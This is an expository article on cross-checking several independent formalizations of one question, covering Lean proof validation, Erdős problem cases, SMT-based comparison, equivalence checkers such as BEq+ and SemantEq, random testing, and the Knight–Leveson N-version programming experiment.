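# Cross-checking several independent formalizations of one question

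## What is a formalization, and why write more than one?

A formalization is a version of a question or requirement written in a language with exact logical meaning. The word also refers to the act of writing one, and the person or AI model that writes it is called the formalizer. Mathematicians formalize conjectures so that a computer can check proofs of them. Software engineers formalize requirements, usually calling the results "specifications", so that a computer can check programs against them. In both fields, the formal version represents something a person expressed in ordinary language, and it can be precise but still miss what that person meant. One safeguard is cross-checking, in which several formalizers write the same question separately and someone then tests whether their versions agree.

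### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a proof assistant, software in which people, and now AI systems, write statements and proofs for mechanical checking. Its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms that the file and its imports declare. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes a series of further checks. A user can list the axioms behind a theorem, which exposes unfinished proofs among the results it depends on. lean4checker replays the stored proofs through the kernel. The strictest check, Comparator, takes a trusted copy of the statement, builds the untrusted proof in an isolated environment and confirms that the proof establishes exactly that statement. *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends Comparator for high-risk settings such as prize competitions, where somebody may be trying to cheat,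 and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones.

At every level of checking, the check is meaningful only if the formal statement corresponds to its informal meaning. The developers list human error in the trusted statement as a risk that remains even after Comparator has accepted the proof.

A theorem's name doesn't establish what its formal statement means. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and call it TheRiemannHypothesis without its being the Riemann Hypothesis. A user can even redefine the natural numbers, so that a line that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem states something else. The maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, have checked the statements of several famous problems it contains. For any other theorem, the community requires that a Lean expert be able to confirm that the formal statement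 matches the claim.

An AI system can now return an answer together with a Lean proof that no person has read. A reader who trusts the checker can skip the proof, but still has to read the statement. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a website that collects the open questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, which Nguyễn (2025) opened, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the formal statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, then explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had settled the easier one, but the harder one, from the original paper, appeared to be still open. The proof was valid, and Bloom confirmed that it answered a question Erdős had posed in at least one place.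 But anyone who took "problem 124" to mean the version in the original paper would have wrongly concluded that Aristotle had solved it.

Researchers who test AI systems on open problems now build the distinction into their procedure. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. They counted a conjecture as resolved only when Comparator accepted a proof or disproof of the identical trusted statement. One model, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, resolved two of them. An open-source library supplied 50 of the 68 statements. An automatic pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each against the original problem, so their faithfulness depends on one mathematician's reading.

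The choice of reading can change the answer, as in an earlier case that Adamczewski and Bloom recount. Part of Erdős problem 741 concerns the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. The term has an exact, an upper and a lower version, and each gives a different formal question. An AI agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the question for lower density remains open.

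### One question, three formalizations

The possible errors are easier to see in a much smaller question. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one from a standard set of programming exercises. The task is to take a list of integers, indexed from 0, and return the largest index i at which the element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such index. For the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] the intended answer is 1, because the 0 at index 1 is smaller than the 6 before it and every later element is larger than the one before it.

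Two abbreviations keep the formulas short. Let a be the list, |a| its length and r the answer.

descent(i, a) means: 1 ≤ i < |a| ∧ a[i] < a[i−1]

last(r, a) means: ∀i (descent(i, a) → i ≤ r)

The formula descent(i, a) holds when i is a valid index and the element there is smaller than the one before it, and last(r, a) holds when no descent occurs after index r. The sign ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

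The first formalization is too permissive:

r = −1 ∨ (descent(r, a) ∧ last(r, a))

It reads: the answer is −1, or it is the index of the last drop. The formalizer has remembered that −1 is sometimes a proper answer and forgotten to say when. The second is too strict:

descent(r, a) ∧ last(r, a)

Here the answer must be the index of the last drop, and the formula never allows −1. The third is correct:

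(descent(r, a) ∧ last(r, a)) ∨ (r = −1 ∧ ¬∃i descent(i, a))

It allows −1 only when the list contains no drop at all.

On [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the permissive formula admits 1 through its second half and −1 through its first. The strict formula admits only 1, which is the answer the asker wants, so this list doesn't reveal its fault. The fault appears on a list that only rises, such as [1, 2, 3], where the intended answer is −1 but the strict formula admits no answer. The permissive formula appears correct on that second list.

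| Formalization | Answers admitted for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] | Answers admitted for [1, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| Too permissive | 1 and −1 | −1 |
| Too strict | 1 | none |
| Correct | 1 | −1 |

The correct formula can be shortened to (r = −1 ∨ descent(r, a)) ∧ last(r, a). This admits the same answers as the longer version because, when r is −1, last(r, a) can hold only if there are no drops. The shorter form differs from the permissive formula only in the placement of its brackets, so a person skimming the two could easily think they are equivalent. The two correct versions look quite different even though they are equivalent.

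The two kinds of error also have different consequences. Dai and colleagues give a faulty program for the task that scans the list from the end and stops just before index 1. On [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] it returns −1. The permissive formula admits that answer, so the program passes. A program that ignored its input and always returned −1 would pass too. The error in the strict formula is easier to notice, because no program can satisfy that formula on a rising list. Any attempt to prove a program correct for all lists must therefore fail, which will lead someone to look for the reason.

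There is evidence that weak specifications slip through proofs in this way. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an audit of verified Lean code in which the auditors identified 81 flawed reference specifications. Three AI systems that had to prove programs against the specifications noticed only about half of the flaws. On most of the others, they certified a program against the flawed version (34, 33 and 24 times for the three systems), more often when the flaw made the specification weaker. Comparing one specification with another exposed most of the flaws.

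The figures in *AuXSpec* (2026), a study of program specifications, support the same conclusion. Human reviewers found errors in 21 of 300 test problems, and a proof attempt exposed an error in one more. The study counts 14 errors in specifications. Before any reviewer noticed the errors in nine of those specifications, Lean had accepted proofs that an executable test agreed with the specification. The theorems were true because the tests implemented the same wrong conditions as the specifications.

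### Admitted cases and intended cases

A case is a list together with an answer. Let A be the set of cases that a formalization admits, and U the set that the asker intends. A formalization is correct when A = U, too permissive when A contains a case not in U, and too strict when U contains a case not in A. Dai and colleagues use the logicians' terms, calling a formula sound if A ⊆ U and complete if U ⊆ A. The permissive formula is therefore complete but unsound.

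A single formalization can both accept a wrong answer and reject the right one. Suppose the asker wants the largest index at which a list drops, but the formalizer writes "smallest index". The list [3, 1, 2, 0] drops at indices 1 and 3, so the formula accepts 1 and rejects 3, the answer the asker wants.

The formula determines A, and a computer can often establish whether two formulas determine the same set. Dai and colleagues define U as the set of cases the user has in mind or, for an ambiguous text, the reading the user has in mind, so only the asker knows it. The English sentence narrows U down without fixing it. The word "index", for instance, leaves open whether counting starts at 0 or at 1, and someone who counts from 1 would expect the answer 2 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3]. If the asker wrote U out in full logical detail, the result would be one more formalization, and the asker might get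 it wrong too. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him what he meant by problem 124, but Bloom suggested, as what he called pure speculation, that Erdős may have been thinking of the hard version all along and miswritten it when he posed the easy one.

### The basic procedure

Since nobody can compare A with U mechanically, cross-checking compares one A with another. In its plainest form it has four steps.

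1. Two or more formalizers receive the same question in ordinary language.
2. Each writes a formalization without seeing the others' work or talking to them.
3. Somebody compares the results, either by trying to prove that they admit the same cases or by trying them on examples.
4. If the formalizations agree, they go forward as probably correct. If they differ, somebody finds a case on which they differ and goes back to the question, or to the asker, to learn which verdict is right.

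The idea comes from N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced in 1977. Several teams write the same program from one specification without contacting each other, and a mechanism then compares the programs' outputs or takes a vote among them. Chen and Avizienis conjectured that working separately would make two versions much less likely to have identical faults.

A vote suits a machine that must act at once, but someone checking a formalization can usually stop to investigate a disagreement. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software for designing low-energy circuits, describes stopping in this way. The software has two implementations, one of them the reference, and if their outputs differ by even a single byte, work stops until someone explains the difference. The paper presents this as N-version programming with N = 2. Most developers had dropped the practice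 because writing everything twice doubles the cost, but the paper argues for reviving it because an AI system can now produce the second version in weeks.

Whether a comparison detects a mistake depends only on whether the two formalizations differ, so it can work even when both are wrong. Suppose one formalizer writes the permissive formula for the list question and another writes the correct one. The formulas differ on whether −1 is an acceptable answer for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], and the asker can settle that without reading any logic. If the second formalizer writes the strict formula instead, both formulas are wrong, but they still give different results for the same list, so the comparison still reveals a problem.

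If both write the permissive formula, they agree, so the wrong formalization passes and people trust it more than they would have if it had been written only once. This could plausibly happen with the list question, because a language model that Dai and colleagues asked thirty times produced the permissive formula more often than the correct one. The audit in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* found a few similar cases, in which an AI system proved its own specification equivalent to a flawed reference. In some, the system's specification contained the same bug or reused the same faulty helper definition. In others, both specifications were impossible to satisfy on some input.

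Suppose two formalizers each get one question in ten wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on one question in a hundred, and comparing their formalizations still catches the cases where they are wrong in different ways. If they always make the same mistakes on the same questions, the comparison catches nothing, and a wrong formalization passes on one question in ten, just as it would with a single formalizer.

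## How are two formalizations compared?

A cross-check can catch a mistake only if somebody can tell that two formalizations differ. For a question with inputs and answers, like the list question, an SMT solver can often determine whether they do. Theorems in a proof assistant are harder to compare, because Lean will accept a proof that two unrelated theorems are equivalent. When no useful proof is available, people try both versions on examples, which can reveal a difference but can't rule one out.

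### Asking a solver for a difference

An SMT solver takes a logical formula over numbers, arrays and similar data and decides, where it can, whether any values make it true. To compare two formalizations F and G, a person gives the solver a formula that is true exactly when they disagree:

(F ∧ ¬G) ∨ (G ∧ ¬F)

If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no values make F and G differ, so they are equivalent. If it returns "satisfiable", it also supplies a distinguishing example, which is a set of values on which they differ. If it returns "unknown" or doesn't reply within the time limit, the result doesn't show whether they are equivalent.

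For the list question, let F be the permissive formula and G the short correct one:

F: r = −1 ∨ (descent(r, a) ∧ last(r, a))

G: (r = −1 ∨ descent(r, a)) ∧ last(r, a)

When r is not −1, F and G both reduce to descent(r, a) ∧ last(r, a), so they can't disagree. When r is −1, F is true for every list, while G is true only if the list has no drop. They therefore disagree exactly when r is −1 and the list has a drop. The solver should return "satisfiable" with such a case, for example the list [1, 0] with the answer −1, so the difference can be found without anyone noticing the brackets.

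Splitting the query in two gives more information. F ∧ ¬G is satisfied by the cases that only F admits, and G ∧ ¬F by the cases that only G admits. If F ∧ ¬G is unsatisfiable, G admits everything that F admits, or in logical terms, F implies G. The table gives the results, worked out by hand, for four formulas, each compared with the short correct one. "Smallest index" is the mistaken version that specifies the first drop instead of the last.

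| Formula | Case that only this formula admits | Case that only the correct formula admits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long form | none | none | equivalent |
| Too permissive | [1, 0] with −1 | none | correct formula is stricter |
| Too strict | none | empty list with −1 | correct formula is more permissive |
| "Smallest index" | [3, 1, 2, 0] with 1 | [3, 1, 2, 0] with 3 | neither implies the other |

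A one-way implication shows which formalization is stricter, but not which is right, because the correct one could be either the stricter or the more permissive of the two. It does narrow the asker's question to whether the extra cases allowed by the more permissive formalization belong.

Solvers sometimes fail on formulas like these because the definition of last(r, a) contains "for every i", the list can have any length, and no procedure can settle every formula of that sort. A common workaround is to limit the comparison to lists of, for example, at most ten elements, so that "for every i" becomes ten separate conditions. A distinguishing example found this way still shows that the formalizations differ, but "unsatisfiable" proves equivalence only for lists up to that length.

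### A common vocabulary

The comparison above works because both formulas use a for the list and r for the answer, and both count positions from 0. If another formalizer counts from 1, the solver reports a difference, even though everyone may have understood the question the same way. Somebody first has to supply a translation that adds 1 to every position and leaves −1 unchanged. If the formulas agree after translation, they differ only in how they count positions.

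The problem grows when formalizers invent their own terms. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, discuss the sentence "Every country located in EU is an EU country". (FOL is first-order logic, the standard logic of "for every" and "there is".) Two formalizers might write:

∀x (Country(x) ∧ InEU(x) → EUCountry(x))

∀y (CountryInEU(y) → EUCountry(y))

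A person would read the two formulas as equivalent, but a solver treats CountryInEU as a bare symbol unrelated to Country or InEU. It can therefore construct a model in which an object satisfies CountryInEU but neither Country nor InEU, which makes the first formula true and the second false. Adding the definition CountryInEU(x) ↔ Country(x) ∧ InEU(x) makes the two provably equivalent. That definition is a claim about what the words mean, and a person has to accept it before the proof is useful.

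An earlier benchmark, MALLS, was meant to avoid this step. Its scoring program paired the symbols automatically, built a truth table, and reported the share of columns on which the two formulas agreed. Brunello and colleagues show that the EU pair scores only 7/8 on this measure. Two formulas that differ only because one has "some" where the other has "every" score a perfect 1, because the truth table leaves those words out.

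Two formalizations may use symbols that can't be translated into each other. In *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), Brunello, Curaba and colleagues give the example "Every student passed some exam". One formalizer treats passing as a relation between a student and an exam, another uses the single property PassedSomeExam, and a third says that the student received a sufficient grade in an exam. All three can be reasonable, but the version with PassedSomeExam can't express which exam a student passed, and only the version with grades can express a grade. Brunello and colleagues argue that comparing formulas isn't a well-defined task until somebody has fixed what the symbols mean. Matching symbols by how similar their names look is unreliable, since two names for one concept may look nothing alike. They recommend giving every formalizer the same list of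 symbols with a glossary, then using logical equivalence as the only measure. This makes the comparison reliable, but a mistake in the glossary passes into every version.

### Why any two theorems are equivalent

The list formulas are true for some combinations of list and answer and false for others, so calling them equivalent means that they agree on every combination. "There are infinitely many primes" and "2 + 2 = 4" have no inputs and are both true, so they are equivalent by the usual definition.

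Lean accepts a proof that "there are infinitely many primes" is equivalent to "2 + 2 = 4". To prove that the first statement implies the second, one assumes that there are infinitely many primes and proves 2 + 2 = 4 without using the assumption. The other direction works the same way, with Euclid's proof. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the pair "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational", both of which are in Mathlib. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the more extreme example that 1 + 1 = 2 is provably equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem, now that Lean has a proof of each. These equivalence proofs are correct, but they don't show whether the statements mean the same thing.

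Whether an equivalence proof is informative depends on what the prover can prove outright. If two people formalize an open conjecture and nobody can prove or refute either version, a proof of one from the other has to use the assumption, so it is informative. Erdős problem 124 is a mixed case because Aristotle proved only the easy version. Any statement now implies the easy version, including the hard version. But nobody can derive the hard version from the easy one without solving the hard one, so the check would still show a difference, at least until somebody solves it. Stronger provers make the plain equivalence check less useful because they can prove more statements outright.

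*AIProver* (2026) describes a less obvious form of the same problem. If automation can prove a theorem on its own, every statement implies it, including its own special cases. A formalization that states only a special case can then pass as equivalent to the general theorem it was supposed to state.

### BEq and BEq+

The usual response is to limit the proof that connects the two statements. If they differ only in wording, a short proof that mostly rearranges the words should lead from one to the other, so the checker can reject any proof that is longer or uses more powerful methods.

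Lean has a built-in relation for comparing expressions, called definitional equality, which holds when unfolding definitions and computing turns one expression into the other. It is too narrow for comparing formalizations. For example, when n is a natural number, it treats n + 0 and n as equal but not 0 + n and n, because of how Lean defines addition. *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a looser test, BEq (bidirectional extended definitional equivalence).

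To compare statements P and Q, BEq assumes Q and looks for a proof of P that uses it. It first runs a Lean command that searches the library for a theorem to finish the proof. If that fails, a language model writes several attempts using only eleven basic proof commands. BEq then swaps P and Q and accepts the pair only if both directions succeed. In one example, both statements say that a finite group with an even number of elements contains an element other than the identity that is its own inverse. One statement expresses "even" with Lean's Even, and the other with a remainder of 0 on division by 2. The two-line proof converts the remainder condition into Even, then applies the other statement.

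Liu and colleagues tested BEq on 200 pairs, each consisting of a model-written formalization and the reference from ProofNet, a collection of 371 undergraduate exercises with formal versions. Four experts judged which pairs were equivalent. BEq accepted 51 of the 70 equivalent pairs and none of the other 130, which gives it a precision (the share of accepted pairs that the experts also judged equivalent) of 100% and a recall (the share of equivalent pairs that it accepted) of 72.86%. A language model asked directly for a verdict, with a majority taken over 16 answers, had a higher recall of 85.71% but a precision of only 70.59%.

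Liu and colleagues traced the 19 misses to two causes. In ten, the language model failed to write a proof that should have been possible. In the other nine, a small difference in mathematical English was a large one in Lean. For example, one version of "there are infinitely many primes congruent to −1 modulo 6" was written as a claim that a type is infinite and the other as a claim that a set is infinite, and the permitted steps weren't enough to prove the two equivalent.

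They also tested looser rules. Requiring a proof in only one direction instead of two produced 22 wrong acceptances, because a stricter statement implies a weaker one. Allowing every Lean command while still requiring both directions produced at most three. So in 2025 the limit on proof commands seemed to matter little, but the model writing the proofs had only 20 billion parameters and couldn't prove many exercises outright.

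*Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEq+, which replaces that model with a fixed sequence of proof commands. It gives the same result every time and runs on an ordinary processor. To avoid the trap, BEq+ counts its library search as successful only if the proof it finds uses the other statement. If the search fails, BEq+ tries to match one statement's conclusion to the other's and derive the remaining hypotheses. It then tries adding the other statement's conclusion as a known fact and finishing by simplification and arithmetic.

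To test such checkers, Poiroux and colleagues released ProofNetVerif, which has 3,752 entries. Each contains an exercise in English, a reference formalization, a model-written formalization, and a person's judgement of whether the model's version matches the English. People judged 1,142 of the model-written versions correct. BEq+ had a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 48.3%, which means it accepted about 550 correct versions and about 11 incorrect ones, and missed about 590 correct ones. A simpler variant that uses only the library search accepted no incorrect versions but only 30.9% of the correct ones.

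With a recall that low, BEq+ understates how well a model formalizes. GPT-4o with the best sampling method got 45.1% of the ProofNet exercises right by human judgement, but only 23.4% by BEq+. BEq+ still ranks models well, because it misses correct formalizations at a similar rate for each of them. Across 65 combinations of model and method, its scores had a correlation of 0.974 with accuracy as judged by humans. This correlation is useful for comparing models but little help in a cross-check, which requires a decision about each pair of formalizations.

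The two kinds of checker error have different consequences in a cross-check. A missed equivalence makes a person investigate two correct formalizations, and with a recall near one half, this could happen to about half of the pairs that are correct but worded differently. It also splits groups in plurality voting, where the largest set of equivalent formalizations wins. A false equivalence hides a real difference, so nobody investigates it. *ITPEval* (2026), which applies BEq to translations between proof assistants, notes that two Lean proofs back every acceptance, while a rejection means only that a restricted search found none.

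### Stronger provers and the checkers of 2026

By 2026 language models could prove far more, which made it possible to measure the weakness of a plain equivalence check. Li and colleagues took 104 pairs that people had labelled equivalent but a later review found were not, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove that each statement in a pair implied the other. When the prompt asked only for a proof that Lean would accept, the model succeeded in both directions for 43 pairs under one wording and 45 under another, so a checker that relied on Lean's acceptance alone would have wrongly passed about two in five.

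Even without a strong prover, BEq+ can mistake unrelated easy theorems for equivalent ones. Yu and colleagues assembled 50 pairs of unrelated but provable statements, such as n · 1 = n for natural numbers and s = s for a string. BEq+ accepted 94–96% of the pairs as equivalent, depending on its setup. It restricts the library search, but its later steps can prove an easy goal without needing the other statement.

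Of the 2,236 ProofNetVerif pairs that people had labelled inequivalent and that Yu and colleagues could use, BEq+ wrongly accepted two in its original form and 16 with GPT-5.6 Luna as the prover, which is still under 1%. Most ProofNet exercises are probably too hard for automation to prove in a step or two, and a model's mistakes in formalizing them usually produce another hard statement rather than a trivial one. The 104 pairs from the review are more like the pairs in a cross-check, though, because both versions were attempts at the same sentence and differ in small ways.

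Both papers propose a replacement. SemantEq, the checker of Li and colleagues, starts from a list of permitted steps. A chain of these must lead from each statement to the other:

- rearranging the logic without adding or removing content
- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" from the library
- adding a variable, or filling one in with a specific value
- weakening a statement, for instance by dropping one of two conclusions.

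The program inspects the complete proof that Lean stores, not the commands that produced it, because a command can name the other statement without using it. The program also reruns its steps with the assumption removed. If they still prove the goal, the assumption was not needed and the program rejects the proof.

SemantEq can search for proofs itself or audit a language model's proofs. SemantEq's own search accepted none of the inequivalent pairs in the test part of ProofNetVerif. It also accepted none of 100 inequivalent pairs chosen to be difficult, while BEq+ accepted 54. Li and colleagues included every test pair on which BEq+ had failed in those 100, so 54% isn't a rate to expect elsewhere. In 18 of the 100 pairs, one statement carried an extra claim that was easy to prove, and BEq+ accepted all 18. An extra claim was also the most common fault among the benchmark pairs that the review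 relabelled.

Of 407 equivalent pairs, searching without a model identified 266, while auditing proofs written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol identified 330. The audit still accepted none of the 104 inequivalent pairs. Giving the search nearly nine times the computing time added at most three pairs, because the pairs it missed needed a kind of step it isn't designed to take.

The table puts the results together. Only the rows that share a test set are comparable.

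| Checker | Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEq | 200 pairs labelled by experts | 100% | 72.9% |
| BEq+ | ProofNetVerif, 3,752 pairs | 98.0% | 48.3% |
| BEq+ | ProofNetVerif test part, 1,303 pairs, relabelled | 95.8% | 61.8% |
| SemantEq, own search | same 1,303 pairs | 100% | 65.6% |
| SemantEq, auditing model-written proofs | 511 pairs once labelled equivalent, relabelled | 100% | 81.1% |

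Yu and colleagues' checker, ACE, compares the assumptions and conclusions of two statements separately. It looks for a single matching of the variables that makes the assumptions equivalent and the conclusions equivalent. For example, "if x > 0 then x + y > 0" matches "if b > 0 then a + b > 0", with x as b and y as a. ACE's verdict is "equivalent", "not equivalent" or "inconclusive". It accepted none of the 50 unrelated pairs, but it also rejects "if not Q then not P" as a version of "if P then Q", although the two are logically equivalent. Of 787 pairs that the researchers' own review judged to have the same meaning, ACE accepted 57–59% and declared about 32% not equivalent. Someone using it in a cross-check would have to read "not equivalent" as meaning that the statements are arranged differently, though they may still have the same meaning.

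The human labels behind all these figures are also uncertain. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 reference formalizations in the Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, and corrected them before building ProofNetVerif. Li and colleagues later changed 102 labels in the test part from equivalent to inequivalent, which raised SemantEq's recall from 51.4% to 65.6%. They reviewed most of those pairs because their own tools had failed to certify them, which tends to favour the tools, though a person made each decision. Yu and colleagues dispute 340 pairs labelled equivalent across the whole collection. In one pair, the reference states that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd natural number n, while the other version states it for every odd integer n. Mathematicians would disagree about whether these are the same exercise.

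All of these checkers treat one of the two formalizations as a trusted reference. A cross-check has two attempts and no trusted reference, so acceptance shows only that the attempts agree.

### Trying both versions on examples

When people can't prove how two formalizations are related, they can apply both to concrete cases and compare the results. A single disagreement proves that the formalizations differ, but agreement, even on many cases, proves nothing about the cases not tested. The choice of cases therefore matters a great deal.

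Intended cases come first because the asker can supply them. For example, the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] should give 1. These cases catch a formula that is too strict in an ordinary situation, but not one that is too permissive, since a permissive formula accepts the right answer along with wrong ones. To catch that kind, the tester needs near-miss cases, which pair an ordinary input with a plausible but wrong answer, such as the same list with the answer −1.

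A tester can also look for near-misses by altering the formula. In their 2025 paper Brunello and colleagues generated wrong formulas by making a single edit: swapping "and" for "or", swapping "every" for "some", or adding or removing a "not". They used these to find out whether language models could pick out the original, but such formulas can also guide the choice of test cases. Take "Tom likes every cat that is red":

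∀x ((cat(x) ∧ red(x)) → like(Tom, x))

If a formalizer of "Tom likes all red cats" writes ∧ in place of →, the formula means that everything in the world is a red cat that Tom likes. Both versions are true in a world that contains only red cats that Tom likes, but adding a dog makes the ∧ version false. A good test set should include a case that distinguishes the versions for each such edit.

Boundary cases are inputs at the edge of a rule, where formalizers tend to choose differently. For the list question, these include the empty list, a list of one element, a list that only rises, and a list with equal neighbours such as [2, 2], which distinguishes "smaller than" from "no larger than". A computer can also check every small case. Pairing each of the 40 lists of at most three elements with values 0, 1 or 2 with each of the answers −1, 0, 1 and 2 gives 160 cases, which are enough to distinguish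 the correct formula from the permissive, strict and "smallest index" versions.

Random inputs are easy to produce in bulk, and their chance of revealing a difference between two formalizations is simple to calculate. If the formalizations disagree on a fraction p of the generator's inputs, one random test misses the difference with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n.

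| Fraction of inputs affected | Missed after 10 tests | After 100 tests | After 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 0.003% | practically never |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

As a rule of thumb, if a fraction p of inputs reveals a difference between two formalizations, it takes about 3/p tests to find the difference with 95% probability, or roughly 300 tests when p is 1%.

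The fraction p depends on both the formulas and the test generator. Suppose a tester draws lists of five different numbers in random order and picks the proposed answer at random from −1 to 4. The permissive and correct formulas disagree whenever the answer is −1 and the list has a drop, which is about one test in six, so twenty tests miss the difference less than 3% of the time. The strict and correct formulas disagree only when the answer is −1 and the list is in rising order. A tester who chooses [1, 2, 3] and −1 by hand finds this difference in one test, but the random generator produces such a case only once in 720 tests. Twenty random tests miss it 97% of the time, and a thousand still miss it 25% of the time. With lists of ten numbers, it occurs once in about 40 million tests, so a million tests would almost certainly miss it.

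### Random tests for assertions about Java code

Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, built random testing into a system called Monty. An assertion here is a statement about what a single method of a Java class does. For example, after a method inserts an element into a list at any valid index, the list holds the new element at that index. A language model writes five formal candidates for the English assertion, and Monty filters them.

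Monty first discards candidates that don't compile. Then it runs the method on inputs from Randoop, a program that generates random tests by calling a class's own methods, so that every object is one the code could produce. Running software on many automatically generated inputs is called fuzz testing. Monty checks that evaluating the assertion doesn't cause a crash and that the assertion holds on every run. In the example, one candidate crashes when the inserted element is null, Java's marker for "no object", because of how it compares the stored value with the inserted one. Another allows only indices less than the size of the list, so it leaves out insertion at the end.

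Monty doesn't require candidates to pass the tests, because the programmer may have written an assertion to expose a bug. It therefore adds a second score. A language model translates each candidate back into English and compares the translation clause by clause with the original sentence. It does this eight times, and Monty drops candidates with a low average. Of those left, Monty keeps the best candidate that passed the tests and the best that failed. If both exist, it searches for an input on which they differ and asks the user what should happen for that input, a procedure called active learning. For list insertion, the two candidates differ when null is inserted.

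The experiment covered 541 assertions from 22 Java classes. On the main set of 416, the first candidate from a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder, was right 75.0% of the time. With the same model, 91.6% of the assertions Monty returned were right. Most of that gain came from withholding doubtful answers, since the share of all 416 tasks that ended with a right assertion rose only to 75.7%. A stronger model, GPT-oss, improved from 85.3% to 89.7% on the same measure.

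Distinguishing examples accounted for little of this. The active-learning step occurred in nine of the 416 tasks for each model. It ended with the right assertion in all nine for GPT-oss and in seven for Qwen2.5-Coder. A program, rather than real users, answered each question from the known correct assertion, so the answers were always truthful. The two failures were still possible because eliminating one candidate does not guarantee that the other is right.

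Running the code also limits which differences the tests can find. Monty chooses the inputs and runs the method to get the results. If the method is correct, every result is correct, so a correct assertion and one that is too permissive will both accept all of them, however many runs there are. Testing for permissiveness therefore requires wrong outputs, which can come from a deliberately broken program or be made up by the tester.

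### Testing a theorem without inputs

The statement "There are infinitely many primes" has no input to vary, but a tester can still check its parts, special cases and consequences. Li and colleagues cite audits of formal benchmarks that found three kinds of faulty statement that simple tests can detect: those with missing hypotheses, those about the wrong domain, and those that were true only because nothing satisfied their hypotheses.

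Definitions usually have inputs, so the methods above apply to them. The checker in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) compares definitions as well as theorems, and it accepts 2 * n as a definition of "double" where the reference has n + n. Its results on theorems matched those of BEq+ for 90.9% of 19,072 declarations, but BEq+ doesn't handle definitions. When a proof of equivalence fails, examples can show that two definitions differ. The three readings of "density" in Erdős problem 741 agree on the even numbers, which have density 1/2 under each, but differ on the numbers that begin with the digit 1. The share of such numbers up to N keeps moving between about 1/9 and about 5/9 as N grows, so this set has a lower density of 1/9, an upper density of 5/9 and no exact density.

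Special cases come from dropping the words "for every" and substituting specific values. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a formalizer forgets "greater than 2", substituting 2 shows that the statement is false. Similarly, −3 distinguishes a claim about odd integers from one about odd natural numbers, because only the first covers it. One object that meets all the hypotheses is enough to show that they are satisfiable. If nobody can find one, the theorem may be true only because nothing meets its hypotheses.

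Deriving known consequences from each formalization tests the statement as a whole. For example, Goldbach's conjecture implies that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, because subtracting 3 leaves an even number greater than 2. If one formalizer wrote "every sufficiently large even number", the derivation fails for small numbers, which shows that this version is weaker. The derivation has to use the conjecture, because a consequence that a prover can establish without the conjecture follows from any formalization. To detect a version that is too strong, somebody can look for a consequence already known to be false.

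## Do independently written programs fail independently?

How much a cross-check catches depends on whether separate authors make their mistakes independently. Researchers have studied this with programs for forty years, because they can run a program on a million inputs and count every wrong answer. Their results are relevant to formalization because a programmer, like a formalizer, has to turn a requirement in ordinary language into something exact. The comparison is imperfect because a program can also fail in ways a formula can't, such as by running out of memory.

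### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Early supporters of N-version programming estimated its benefits by assuming that separately written programs fail independently. John Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, doubted this because they suspected that people make mistakes on the same parts of a hard problem even when they work alone. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the experiment they designed to test the assumption.

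The program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. It read up to 100 radar points and a set of parameters, checked fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the results into a decision. The problem came from an aerospace company. A research institute had already used it in a smaller experiment, so Knight and Leveson could rewrite the specification to remove ambiguities that had caused trouble there.

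Nine students in Virginia and eighteen in Irvine each wrote a version in Pascal. They were told not to discuss the project with one another, and they sent their questions by e-mail. If a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. Each student also received fifteen sample inputs with the expected outputs, and a function for comparing real numbers at limited precision, so that harmless rounding differences wouldn't look like failures. Each finished program then had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

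Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th, the "gold" program, which had already been tested on several million cases. Each program produced 241 true-or-false outputs per input, and it failed on an input if it crashed or if any output differed from the gold program's. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million such inputs correspond to about twenty years of use, because a real radar detects nothing unusual most of the time.

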